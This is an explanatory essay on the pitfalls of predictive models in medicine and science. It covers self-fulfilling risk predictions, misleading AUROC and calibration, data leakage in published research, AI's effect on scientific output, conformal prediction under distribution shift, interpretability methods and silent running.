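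van Amsterdam and colleagues give a hypothetical example from cancer care. Radiotherapy can ease advanced cancer but has side effects, so a hospital reserves it for patients whom a model expects to live longest. These are people with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital treats the patients who benefit least. The idea of treating people less because their prospects are poor is not invented. Doctors developed the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer partly to avoid aggressive treatment that seemed futile. van Amsterdam and colleagues present no evidence that it has harmed anyone. For resuscitation, the review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reports that researchers have observed self-fulfilling predictions affecting survival.

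### When the AUROC misleads

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their result for a model with one yes-or-no input, such as whether a tumour grows fast. They assume that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, that they now treat only the group whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold, and that the mix of patients stays the same. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after doctors start using it.

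The model is always self-fulfilling if the predicted outcome is survival and the treatment never lowers either group's chance of surviving. It harms a group if doctors withdraw a treatment that was helping that group, or start one that hurts it. Neither result depends on how accurate the model was beforehand, so even excellent external validation doesn't rule out harm.

The paper also works out what a change in AUROC means in each situation.

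| Whom doctors treat with the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with good prospects | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with good prospects | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The last row describes a common plan for preventive drugs. If the drug works, high-risk patients have fewer heart attacks, the difference between the groups shrinks, and the AUROC falls. A hospital might then abandon a model that was saving lives. So a low AUROC for a model already in use, such as a sepsis alert, doesn't by itself show that the model is failing.

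The assumptions are restrictive because doctors rarely treat everyone or no one. The asthma case falls outside the proof because doctors were already treating asthma patients differently. Hospitals can therefore rely on the table only to a limited extent, and van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend it only for looking back at models that hospitals adopted without proper evaluation. These restrictions don't weaken their main point that a rising AUROC can accompany harm, because a single counterexample is enough to show it. In their simulations, some harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUROC without unusually large treatment effects. The simulations don't show how often this happens in real hospitals.

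### Calibration before and after

Calibration would have revealed the deaths in group B. The model predicted that 40% would survive, and only 20% did. In the paper's simple setting, each group's survival changes by

survival after − survival before = (share treated after − share treated before) × effect of treatment.

For group B, this is (0 − 1) × 0.2 = −0.2. A model that was calibrated before deployment predicts each group's old survival rate. It can remain calibrated only if this product is zero for every group, meaning that either doctors did not change whom they treat or the change made no difference to survival. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for the treatment decision.

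That conclusion is too strong, because the proof covers only the outcome the model predicts. The goal of the pneumonia project was to treat more people at home without more deaths. If it had fully succeeded, death rates would have matched the predictions, so the model would have stayed calibrated, and many patients would have avoided a hospital stay. Similarly, withholding radiotherapy from patients it doesn't help would spare them the side effects without affecting survival.

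The proof also assumes that patients with the same score are all of one kind. Suppose two groups of equal size both have a predicted survival of 40%. When doctors withhold a treatment, survival falls to 20% in one group and rises to 60% in the other. The average is still 40%, so the model looks calibrated and useless, although its use has harmed one group and helped the other. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave such hidden subgroups to later work.

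Retraining can remove the warning that poor calibration provides. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts 9% for patients whose lungs fail after a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. When engineers retrain the model on these records, it predicts 0%. The new prediction is well calibrated, but the hospital never finds out whether improvements in ECMO could have saved such patients.

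### When a risk score is enough

Some researchers think this criticism of ordinary risk models goes too far. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) argue in *Precision psychiatry* that a doctor can reasonably offer an intervention to high-risk patients if trials show it works on average. Suppose a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks at every level of risk. It prevents 10 heart attacks among 100 patients with a 40% risk, and one among 100 patients with a 4% risk. The patients at highest risk then benefit most, so the doctor doesn't need to estimate the effect for each person separately.

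van Amsterdam and colleagues accept much the same reasoning about drugs that lower cholesterol. It works best when doctors add a treatment to existing care and the treatment's relative benefit is similar for everyone. It fails if high-risk patients are already taking the drug, or if they are too ill for it to help. It also gives no support for withdrawing care from patients with low scores, whose risk may be low because of that care. The pneumonia project and the ECMO example both involve withholding care, which is where a risk score is most dangerous.

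### Estimating what each treatment would do

van Amsterdam and colleagues, like van Geloven's group, want developers to estimate each patient's outcome under every treatment the doctor is considering. This requires data from which developers can work out the treatment's effect. *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases*, a review, finds that most available models in its field still predict outcomes only under the care patients happened to receive.

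Randomized trials are the best source of such data, as they were for unexplained drugs, but they are usually too small to show how the effect varies between patients. Testing whether a treatment helps one half of patients more than the other takes about four times as many patients as detecting the average benefit, if the difference between the halves is as large as that benefit. If the difference is half as large, it takes about 16 times as many. Trials also often exclude the patients about whom doctors are most uncertain.

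Developers can use hospital records instead, if they adjust for the reasons some patients received the treatment. In the invented hospital that treated mostly severe cases, they would compare survival between treated and untreated patients of the same severity, then average the differences for the two severity groups, which gives the correct effect of 12.5 percentage points. Developers need to know how doctors chose whom to treat, but they don't need to understand the biology of the treatment. They also need a record of everything that affected both the doctors' choice and survival, and they can't tell from the records whether something is missing.

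Adjustment also fails if one kind of patient always received the same care. If every asthma patient went to intensive care, no statistical method can recover from the records alone what their risk would have been if treated at home. Leaving out the untreated patients doesn't help either. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models for ECMO patients, all of which used only people who had received ECMO. In 11 of those studies, the stated aim was to help decide who should get ECMO.

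Estimates of treatment effects are also harder to check than ordinary predictions. Each patient either receives a treatment or doesn't, so nobody can compare her predicted effect with the true one. A held-out test can measure how well a model predicts survival under the old pattern of care, but measuring its accuracy under a new one requires a trial or further assumptions.

A hospital can avoid relying on those assumptions by testing how using the model affects patients. In a cluster-randomized trial, researchers randomly choose which doctors or wards get access to the model, then compare outcomes across all their patients. This shows whether the model improves care even if nobody can explain the disease or the predictions. Such a trial would have directly measured the extra deaths in group B, which the rising AUROC hid. Van Amsterdam and colleagues write that American and European regulators'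 guidance on monitoring such software mostly concerns predictive performance.

Balcarcel and colleagues support these trials but warn that they are expensive and can take years, during which treatments change and the model may go out of date. Comparing a hospital's death rates before and after it adopts a model is faster, but the hospital may credit the model with an improvement that came from a new drug. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes the option of withholding the treatment a model recommends from some patients, so that researchers can keep learning what happens without it. Withholding an extra phone call after discharge may be acceptable, but withholding intensive care would be very hard to justify.

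## Published research: more papers, narrower topics, hidden errors

It is much harder to tell whether predictive models have sped up research than whether a model helps a hospital's patients, because nobody can run a trial on science as a whole. Success in one field is weak evidence about the others. AlphaFold 2 predicts most natural proteins well, while large models of gene responses have mostly failed to beat simple sums. Counting published successes doesn't show whether research has sped up either, because a common mistake in testing makes models look better than they are.

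### How answers leak into a test

A held-out test works only if the model has learned nothing about the test cases. Leakage occurs when the model gets information about the answers that it would not have in real use. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* compares leakage to giving away the answers before an exam. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) distinguishes eight forms.

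| Form of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test cases | A team tests a model on the cases it was trained on |
| Preparing all the data together | A program fills gaps in the test data using patterns from the whole dataset |
| Choosing inputs on all the data | A researcher picks the genes that best match the illness, then splits the patients into two sets |
| Duplicates | The same record is in both the training and the test set |
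| Inputs that give the answer away | A model predicts high blood pressure from the use of blood-pressure drugs |
| Training on the future | A model forecasts one year's events after training on later years |
| Related cases in both sets | Tissue samples from one patient are in both sets, although the claim is about new patients |
| Unrepresentative test cases | A study of autism leaves out borderline cases, which are the hardest to diagnose |

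Some of these mistakes are easy to make. Suppose a researcher has ten ill and ten healthy patients, and records whether each of 10,000 genes is highly active in each patient. None of the genes has anything to do with the illness, so each matches it only by chance. The probability that a given gene matches in at least 17 of the 20 patients is

(1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.0013,

where the four numbers count the ways to match in exactly 17, 18, 19 and 20 patients. She can therefore expect about 13 such genes. If she picks them out first and only then sets half the patients aside, a model that uses one of these genes will be right for about 85% of the test patients. For new patients it will be right half the time. Had she set the test patients aside before choosing the genes, the test would have revealed this.

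Kapoor and Narayanan use the word "leakage" more broadly than most researchers. They apply it to the X-ray model that recognised hospitals, because its developers could have tested it on the wrong mix of patients. Others would call that problem a distribution shift.

### 648 papers in 30 fields

Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 survey collected 22 papers in which researchers had looked for errors in their own field's use of machine learning. These reviews covered 17 fields, found leakage in every one, and identified problems in 294 studies. The true number of affected studies is probably higher, since most of the reviewers read only the published text and not the code. By May 2024, the updated list in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 affected studies. The increase comes from more people checking, so it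 does not show that errors have become more common.

Twenty of the listed reviews give the number of studies they examined. Together they found problems in 560 of 1,014 studies, or 55%. One review of legal research contributed 156 of the 560, and excluding it lowers the share to 48%. These shares can't be generalized to all of science, because reviewers may have chosen topics where they already suspected trouble. A study with leakage may also have reached a correct conclusion on inadequate evidence. Narayanan has found several such failures in his own work and expects more.

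Errors can also go unnoticed for years. AI Snake Oil describes a cancer paper published in *Nature* in 2020 that was cited more than 600 times before anyone discovered leakage in it.

### Predicting civil wars

Political scientists have long used logistic regression to study why civil wars start. In recent years several teams reported that more complex models predicted these wars far better. Kapoor and Narayanan searched the literature and found 12 papers that predicted civil war, tested their models on separate data and shared complete code. Four of the 12 claimed that complex models beat logistic regression. All four had appeared in leading journals and had leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan found no such errors in the other eight.

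*(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2021), an earlier draft of the study, explains how the errors arose. In a paper by David Muchlinski and colleagues, more than 95% of the values in the test data were missing. The team filled them in with a program that used the training and test data together, including the record of where wars had broken out. Poor countries have more civil wars, so if a country's income is missing, the program will tend to fill in a low income if the country had a war. When the forecasting model receives that low income and outputs "war", it appears to have predicted the war, but the income was filled in using the record that the war had happened.

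Two other teams reused a dataset whose missing values Muchlinski's team had filled in, so they repeated the error while seeming to confirm the result independently. One of those teams had set out to correct other mistakes in Muchlinski's work. The fourth paper's inputs included counts of civil wars taken from other datasets.

When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, the complex models' lead in AUROC fell from 0.14 to 0.01, and no model beat a simple baseline that predicted war wherever there had been one the year before. These errors were visible only in the code, so nobody could have found them by reading the papers.

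Chance can create a false advantage too. Nine of the 12 papers gave no margin of error when they compared models. One of the nine reported an AUROC of 0.85 on test data with only 11 outbreaks of war, but Kapoor and Narayanan calculated that the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.95. The model's lead over simpler ones was well within that range.

### How much leakage matters

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured how much different mistakes inflate a model's score. Roth ran the same analysis on each of 2,047 public datasets, once correctly and once with a deliberate error.

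| Deliberate error | Average rise in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Rescaling or otherwise preparing all the data together | Less than 0.005 |
| Using the test data to decide when to stop training | 0.008 |
| Trying several versions of a model and reporting the best test score | 0.040 |
| Repeating the analysis with ten random starting points and reporting the best | 0.045 |

Preparing the training and test data together mattered least, though many textbooks warn about it most. Reporting the best of several attempts was much worse, although choosing a lucky starting point gave no benefit in datasets with 5,000 or more cases. Using all the data to choose inputs also made little difference in most of the datasets, but these typically had about 1,900 cases and 18 inputs, whereas the invented study above had 500 genes for every patient.

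The count of 648 therefore includes both serious errors and errors that may have changed the results very little. The civil-war papers were an extreme case, because nearly all of Muchlinski's test data had been filled in partly from the outcomes the models were meant to predict. Roth's single-author preprint covers only tables of data, so the pattern may differ for images or proteins. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026), a review of one medical field, found that studies with more severe leakage reported higher accuracy. This would be expected if leakage inflates results, though the studies probably differed in other ways too.

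### More papers and more citations

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), later accepted by *Nature*, is the largest study of AI's effect on research. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The team trained a language model to detect AI use from a paper's title and abstract, and checked its classifications against those of experts. The model identified 310,957 papers that used AI, or 0.75% of the total.

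Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Those who went on to lead a research project did so 1.37 years earlier. "AI" here includes much more than recent neural networks. One of the most common methods was principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique.

The raw averages probably exaggerate the benefit of using AI. Hao and colleagues classify scientists by whether they have published an AI paper, and someone who publishes more has more chances to qualify. Suppose AI has no effect at all and 0.75% of papers use it at random. Half of all scientists write 5 papers in a career and half write 50. The chance that a scientist with n papers has at least one that uses AI is

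1 − 0.9925ⁿ,

or about 4% for 5 papers and 31% for 50. AI users would then average 45 papers and everyone else 24. The users would seem almost twice as productive, although AI had done nothing for them.

In a fairer comparison, Hao and colleagues matched scientists who began using AI in the third year of their careers with others who had a similar record up to then but never used it. By the tenth year, the users were publishing 9.61% more papers a year and receiving 24.45% more citations. These gains are far smaller than the headline figures, and they may still be too large. Scientists who later became very productive were more likely to try AI, which would have removed them from the group that never used it. Scientists who take up a new method early may also be more ambitious or better funded. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish that AI caused the gains.

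### Narrower topics

To measure how wide a range of topics a group of papers covers, the team used a language model that turns each paper into a list of 768 numbers. Papers on similar subjects get similar lists, so each paper can be treated as a point in space. The team drew 1,000 papers at random, found their average position c, and calculated

extent = the largest distance from c to any of the papers.

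They repeated this 1,000 times each for papers that used AI and papers that didn't. The typical extent was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields.

Hao and colleagues found that AI papers are more alike than other papers, but this doesn't establish their claim that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics scientists study. Papers that share any method, such as electron microscopy, might be more alike than papers in general, and some of the similarity could come from shared vocabulary like "neural network". Science as a whole would narrow only if researchers had left other topics to work with AI. If they did the AI work in addition, the total range could stay the same or grow.

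Their evidence on where AI is used is more worrying. Scientists used it more in topics with plenty of data, and the correlation rose from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.43 since 2023. AI use was almost unrelated to a topic's earlier citations and funding. If careers reward AI papers, scientists have a reason to move towards questions that existing data can answer. Fields with weak theory often have little data too, so they could lose researchers they need.

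The team also looked at whether papers that cite the same earlier work cite one another. If n papers cite it, they form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the team calculated

engagement = number of pairs in which one paper cites the other / [n(n − 1)/2].

Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite each other than papers that cited the same ordinary paper. Hao and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers are crowding around popular results without building on each other's work. But the papers that cited an AI paper also covered a slightly wider range of topics than those that cited an ordinary one. Both findings could arise because researchers in unrelated fields use the same tool and have little reason to cite each other.

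*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Papers that used AI scored higher on measures of novelty as well as citations, especially when researchers had adapted the AI to their subject. Both studies can be right, because papers can each be new in some way and still cluster around the same few problems. Both rely on publication records, which don't show whether the papers' findings are true.

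### What scientists do with the time they save

AI that takes over the tedious parts of research may leave scientists less time for careful work, the opposite of what people often hope. Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*, use a mathematical model to show why. They assume that the tools save time and make no mistakes. They write about language models, but the argument applies to any tool with these properties.

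In the model, a researcher spends time s finding out whether a project is worthwhile. She then needs time a to produce a publishable paper, and can spend more time b improving it. She chooses b, and which projects to drop, to maximize her scientific value per month.

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that every project is equally promising and that b months of improvement achieve a share 1 − e^(−b) of its potential. She then maximises

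(1 − e^(−b)) / (s + a + b).

If s + a is four months, she does best to spend 1.9 months on improvements. She then publishes two papers a year, each reaching 86% of its potential. If a tool cuts s + a to one month, she does best to spend only 1.1 months on improvements, and she publishes between five and six papers a year, each reaching 68%. She spends less time on each paper because she could use that time to start a new one. In the general model, papers become more thorough only when the tool speeds up the improvements.

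Duede and colleagues summarise this as doing "more, less well", though in the example the total value of the researcher's work more than doubles. The danger is to other scientists, who may spend years building on a false result if she skips the check that would have found leakage. The model doesn't include this harm, and it hasn't yet been tested against data on how researchers spend their time.

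### What AlphaFold changed

AlphaFold is the most promising place to look for a real acceleration, because its predictions are accurate and became available to almost everyone at once. *Introductory Notes* (Manyika, 2026) reports that more than 3.3 million scientists in over 190 countries have used its database of over 200 million predicted structures. Manyika is a senior executive at Google, which owns AlphaFold's developer, though he acknowledges that AI in science has produced overstated claims and failures.

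The user count is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't show how the predictions changed anyone's work. Someone who looked up one protein out of curiosity counts the same as a laboratory that solved a difficult structure with AlphaFold's help. It is also hard to guess whether the predictions lead scientists to measure more structures experimentally or fewer. Crystallographers can use a prediction to interpret their data, which should increase the number, but other biologists may decide that the prediction is good enough and not measure the structure.

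A comparison between proteins could help to separate these effects. AlphaFold predicts some proteins with high confidence and others with low confidence. Researchers could count the new experiments on each group before and after the predictions became available, and calculate

effect = change for well-predicted proteins − change for poorly predicted proteins.

If experiments rose from 100 to 130 a year in the first group and from 100 to 110 in the second, the estimated effect would be 20 extra experiments a year. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which researchers could partly check by comparing the groups' changes in earlier years.

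Benefits to patients will take longer to measure. A new drug often takes a decade or more to go from a protein target to approval, and AlphaFold 2's predictions have been public only since 2021. Counting the drugs that enter human trials would give an earlier measure, but most such drugs fail, so that count would be another surrogate endpoint.

### Illusions of understanding

In a 2024 article in *Nature*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett, one of Duede's co-authors, argued that AI could lead scientists to believe they understand more than they do. Zittrain's intellectual debt builds up when people lack an explanation, and Messeri and Crockett worry that people may not notice they lack one.

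They describe three ways this could happen. Scientists may mistake a model's accurate predictions for their own understanding of the subject. This mistake would be easy to make with the network that forecast planetary orbits almost perfectly, even though its forces followed no sensible law. Scientists may also think they are exploring every reasonable hypothesis when they are considering only those their tools can test. This fits Hao's finding that AI research concentrates where data are plentiful. Finally, they may treat a model as objective even though its training data reflect particular people's choices about what to record.

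Psychologists have found a similar illusion with everyday objects. Many people think they understand how a zip works, but lower their estimate of their understanding when asked to explain it. This makes the argument plausible, but scientists have more training in checking their explanations, and an experiment on zips doesn't show how often a neural network gives them a false sense of understanding.

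The main reply is that useful instruments and reliable patterns have often come before theory. Galileo found Jupiter's moons with a telescope before anyone had a good theory of how it formed images, and Kepler's ellipses gave Newton something precise to explain. Predictive models have already helped in a similar way on a small scale. Centaur's predictions led psychologists to a readable rule, and DiffDock's suggested where an antibiotic acts. Scientists might have taken longer to find either explanation if they had waited to understand the models before using them.

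The comparison with a telescope is weaker than it looks, because Galileo's telescope gave him new observations, while a predictive model usually finds patterns in observations that scientists already have. Hao and colleagues call for AI that helps scientists collect new kinds of data as well as analyse existing data. The Centaur and DiffDock cases also don't show how often an unexplained prediction leads to an explanation.

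### Measurements that could settle it

An audit of randomly chosen papers would show whether higher output means more knowledge. Suppose 80% of a scientist's results hold up when others check them. If AI helps her publish 9.61% more papers, but only 73% of her results now hold up, she produces no more sound results than before (0.73 × 1.0961 ≈ 0.80). Existing reviews can't reveal a drop of that size because they didn't sample papers at random and rarely compared AI studies with others in the same field.

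To find out whether predictions lead to explanations, researchers could list the discoveries made with and without predictive models in a given year. Five years later, they could count how many in each group had an explanation that had passed an experimental test. They would need to make the list before the outcomes were known, since people remember successes more readily than failures.

Researchers could test Messeri and Crockett's claim more directly by giving a predictive model to a randomly chosen half of a group of biologists and letting everyone study the same cells for a few months. Each biologist would then rate how well she understood the cells and, without the model, predict the results of untried gene changes. If the biologists who had used the model rated their understanding higher but predicted no better than the others, they would have the illusion that Messeri and Crockett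 describe. If they predicted better, they would have learned something from the model that they could use without it.

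## Checks before and during use

Studies of science as a whole will take years, but a hospital or laboratory considering a model has to decide now. If no theory shows where the model will fail, people have to look for its failures. Several checks can help, but each misses some failures.

### Checks on existing data

The easiest check is to compare the model with a simple baseline. This can show that a complex model has learned nothing useful, as comparison with the additive rule did for models of gene responses. But the comparison usually uses average error, so a model can beat the baseline by a wide margin and still fail in rare situations. AI weather models, for example, do very well on ordinary days but worse on record winds.

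Developers can also score each test case by its similarity to the nearest training case and see how accuracy changes with the score. If accuracy falls as cases become less familiar, as it did for models that predict how a drug fits into a protein, users can send unfamiliar cases to an expert or a laboratory. This check doesn't catch spurious correlations in familiar-looking cases, and it raises false alarms. *FailSAE* (2026), a paper on predicting model errors, points out that unfamiliar inputs make errors more likely but don't always cause them.

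Distance also becomes less informative as the number of measurements grows. McCormick warns that a case's nearest and farthest neighbours can end up almost equally far away. Suppose each case has d independent measurements, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The standard deviation of the squared distance between two random cases, as a share of its average, is about

1.18 / √d.

As the number of measurements grows, cases start to look about equally far apart, which makes it hard to tell whether a new case is unlike the training data. If the measurements are independent and uniformly distributed, the standard deviation of the squared distance between two random cases is 84% of the mean with two measurements and less than 4% with 1,000. Real measurements are seldom independent, so the problem is usually milder, but someone still has to decide which differences count. Chemists could build a useful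 distance measure for proteins because they knew that the binding pocket mattered.

A tester can also alter an input when they know how the model should respond to the change. Chemists did this when they changed a protein's binding site so that the drug should no longer fit. The check reveals whether a model fails to use relevant information or relies on irrelevant information. It needs only a little theory. A tester doesn't have to understand pneumonia to know that pasting one hospital's metal token onto another hospital's X-ray should leave the diagnosis unchanged. But testers can only try alterations they have thought of, and an altered case may be so unlike real ones that failing on it matters little in practice.

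### What a clean record can show

Suppose a model makes no serious errors in n independent test cases. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 cases without a failure, the failure rate could therefore still be 1%. The table also shows how likely the test is to include a situation that arises once in 1,000 cases.

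| Clean test cases | Highest plausible failure rate | Chance that a 1-in-1,000 situation appears |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 300 | 1% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

If a model always fails in a situation that affects about one in 1,000 patients, a test of 300 cases will probably miss the problem. A hospital with 50,000 patients a year would encounter it about 50 times.

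The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, which they often aren't. Three hundred temperature readings from one heatwave are closer to one case than to 300. Testers can learn more by deliberately collecting rare situations, if they know which ones to look for. Testing 300 cases of one rare kind without a failure puts a 1% upper limit on the failure rate for that kind.

A prospective test rules out data leaks and tuning to the test data, but the 3/n limit still applies, and it holds only under conditions like those during the test. Google Flu Trends, for example, passed a prospective test and then missed the 2009 flu pandemic.

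### Answers that come with a hit rate

A model can also indicate uncertainty by giving several possible answers. Conformal prediction determines how many are needed for the set to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains that the method works with any model, however poor.

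The user first sets aside some calibration cases, which the model hasn't trained on and whose answers are known. Each one gets an error score, for example

score = 1 − the probability the model gave to the right answer.

With n calibration cases and an error allowance of α, the cut-off is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 99 cases and an allowance of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.80, the set for a new patient includes every diagnosis the model gives a probability of at least 0.20. If the model gives 0.70 to bacterial pneumonia, 0.25 to viral pneumonia and 0.05 to neither, the set contains bacterial and viral pneumonia.

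The guarantee depends on how the new patient's score, which is still unknown, ranks alongside the 99 others. If all 100 patients come from the same distribution, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the right diagnosis. The guarantee holds even with a bad model, but the sets are then too large to be useful.

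The 90% is an average over all patients. Suppose nine in ten patients are easy cases, for whom the sets miss the right diagnosis 5% of the time, and one in ten is a hard case, for whom they miss it 55% of the time. The overall miss rate is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%,

as promised, although a hard patient's set is wrong more often than right. Calibrating the two groups separately would fix this, provided that someone has recorded which patient belongs to which group.

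### How the guarantee fails

Now suppose the hospital opens a specialist unit and half of its patients are hard cases. The miss rate rises to 30%, three times the allowance, although the model and the calculation are unchanged. A new patient's score is more likely to be high than a calibration patient's, so the argument about ranks no longer holds.

Eniolade (2026) gives an extreme example in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*. He trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease using records of 400 patients from a hospital in India, then tested them on 97 patients in Boston. The models' prediction sets were meant to contain the right answer for 90% of patients. They did so for 80% to 98% of test patients in India, depending on the model, but only 21% to 25% in Boston.

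The sets mostly gave no sign of trouble. Four of the five models usually gave a single answer in Boston, as they had in India. One of those four was right for 23.7% of patients, the same share as had the disease, so it had probably labelled everyone ill. The fifth model often produced an empty set, which is at least a visible warning. This was a much harsher test than most models would face, because seven of the 24 inputs were missing in Boston and Eniolade had to fill them in with typical values from India.

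Weighted conformal prediction can correct for some shifts. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, and *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) calls it the standard tool for the problem. Each calibration case gets a weight

w(x) = how common x is in the new setting / how common x was in the old one.

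The cut-off is then the score at which the running sum of weights, starting from the smallest score, reaches 90% of the total weight, which includes the new case's weight. If the new case is so unusual that its weight exceeds 10% of that total, the set includes every possible answer.

In the specialist unit, easy cases would have a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and hard cases a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The correction has a price, because most of the weight now rests on a few patients. A common estimate of how many equally weighted cases a sample is worth is

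(sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights.

For 90 easy and 10 hard calibration cases, this gives only 36.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. Ordinary prediction intervals contained the right value 90.2% of the time without a shift and 82.2% of the time after the team shifted the inputs. Weighting raised this to 90.8%. The team knew the correct weights because it had created the shift itself. A hospital would have to estimate them, and for that it would need many cases from the new setting, but not their outcomes.

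The method also requires every kind of case in the new setting to have occurred in the old one, since otherwise the weight is infinite. The link between input and outcome must also stay the same. *KMM-CP* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate the weights, describes this as realistic in many scientific settings. It may be realistic for a chemist who applies the same laboratory assay to a different mix of molecules. But in the invented X-ray example, a mark that once meant a 90% chance of illness came to mean 50%, and no reweighting of the marks would correct that.

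### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a network's internal workings, partly in the hope of finding failures before they happen. The most encouraging evidence comes from very small models. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 transformers to judge strings of brackets. In the training data, every acceptable string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and nested them properly, while every unacceptable string broke both rules. A model could therefore get a perfect score by either counting the brackets or checking the nesting. The two rules give different answers for a string such as "))((", which has equal numbers of each bracket but nests them wrongly.

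All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. The team looked at which positions in a string each model gave most weight to, without using any unfamiliar strings. Some models had a component that picked out places where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. These models usually went on to reject strings like "))((", which break the nesting rule, so the pattern helped predict which rule a model would follow. But when the team disabled such components, it found that some had been working against the nesting rule, so the pattern was not the cause of the behaviour it predicted.

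The team knew both candidate rules in advance and had hundreds of models to compare. Someone with one large medical model has neither advantage. But there is some evidence from larger systems. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) report in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* that the internal features that help cause a language model's answer best predict whether that answer is correct on unfamiliar inputs. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) suggests using signals like these to decide when to pass a case to another method.

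A more direct test of the problem of the hospital marks had discouraging results. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted false clues in training images, including a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. They confirmed that the trained models relied on these clues, then tried three kinds of explanation method, such as highlighting the influential parts of an image. They also asked 200 people to judge whether a model that identified dog breeds was fit for use. None of the methods helped people who had not been told about possible false clues. Among those who had been told, the only method that helped was one that tests whether a model relies on a concept the user names, and it helped only when the clues were visible.

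Highlighting methods also sometimes pointed to a false clue in models that didn't use it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods can detect unknown clues, so the question is still open. But a hospital should not treat unremarkable highlighted images as evidence that its model is sound.

Much recent work uses sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into thousands of features that people can try to name, with only a few active at a time. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) applied them to the cell models Geneformer and scGPT and found more than 100,000 features, many of which matched known biology, such as genes involved in cell division. Kendiukhov then looked at experiments that had turned down 48 genes that control other genes. Geneformer's features responded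 in a way specific to the controlled genes for only three of the 48.

This fits the models' poor record at predicting gene changes, and might have warned a biologist not to trust them. But Kendiukhov needed data from gene-change experiments to show it, and anyone with such data could have compared the models' predictions with a simple baseline instead. The many sensible-looking features alone would have made the models seem better than they are.

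Even a partly random autoencoder can produce features that look sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of the autoencoders at random values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. People or language models can also misname features. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a protein model, gives the example of a feature described as marking one end of a protein when it also appears at the other end. To address this, the paper turns each description into a prediction that could prove false.

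Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims about a model's workings should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They judge that none of four common families of interpretation methods yet meets all three conditions. These methods can also fail without warning on unfamiliar inputs, when users need them most. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, therefore recommends combining them with checks on the model's behaviour. A researcher who finds a suspicious feature can alter the input it seems to respond to and see whether the prediction changes.

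### Silent running

In silent running, a model makes predictions on live cases and the hospital records them without showing them to staff. Once the outcomes are known, the hospital compares them with the predictions. This tests whether the model works with that hospital's current patients, equipment and record-keeping, which checks on old data can't show. Mass General Brigham did this with the second version of the Epic sepsis model.

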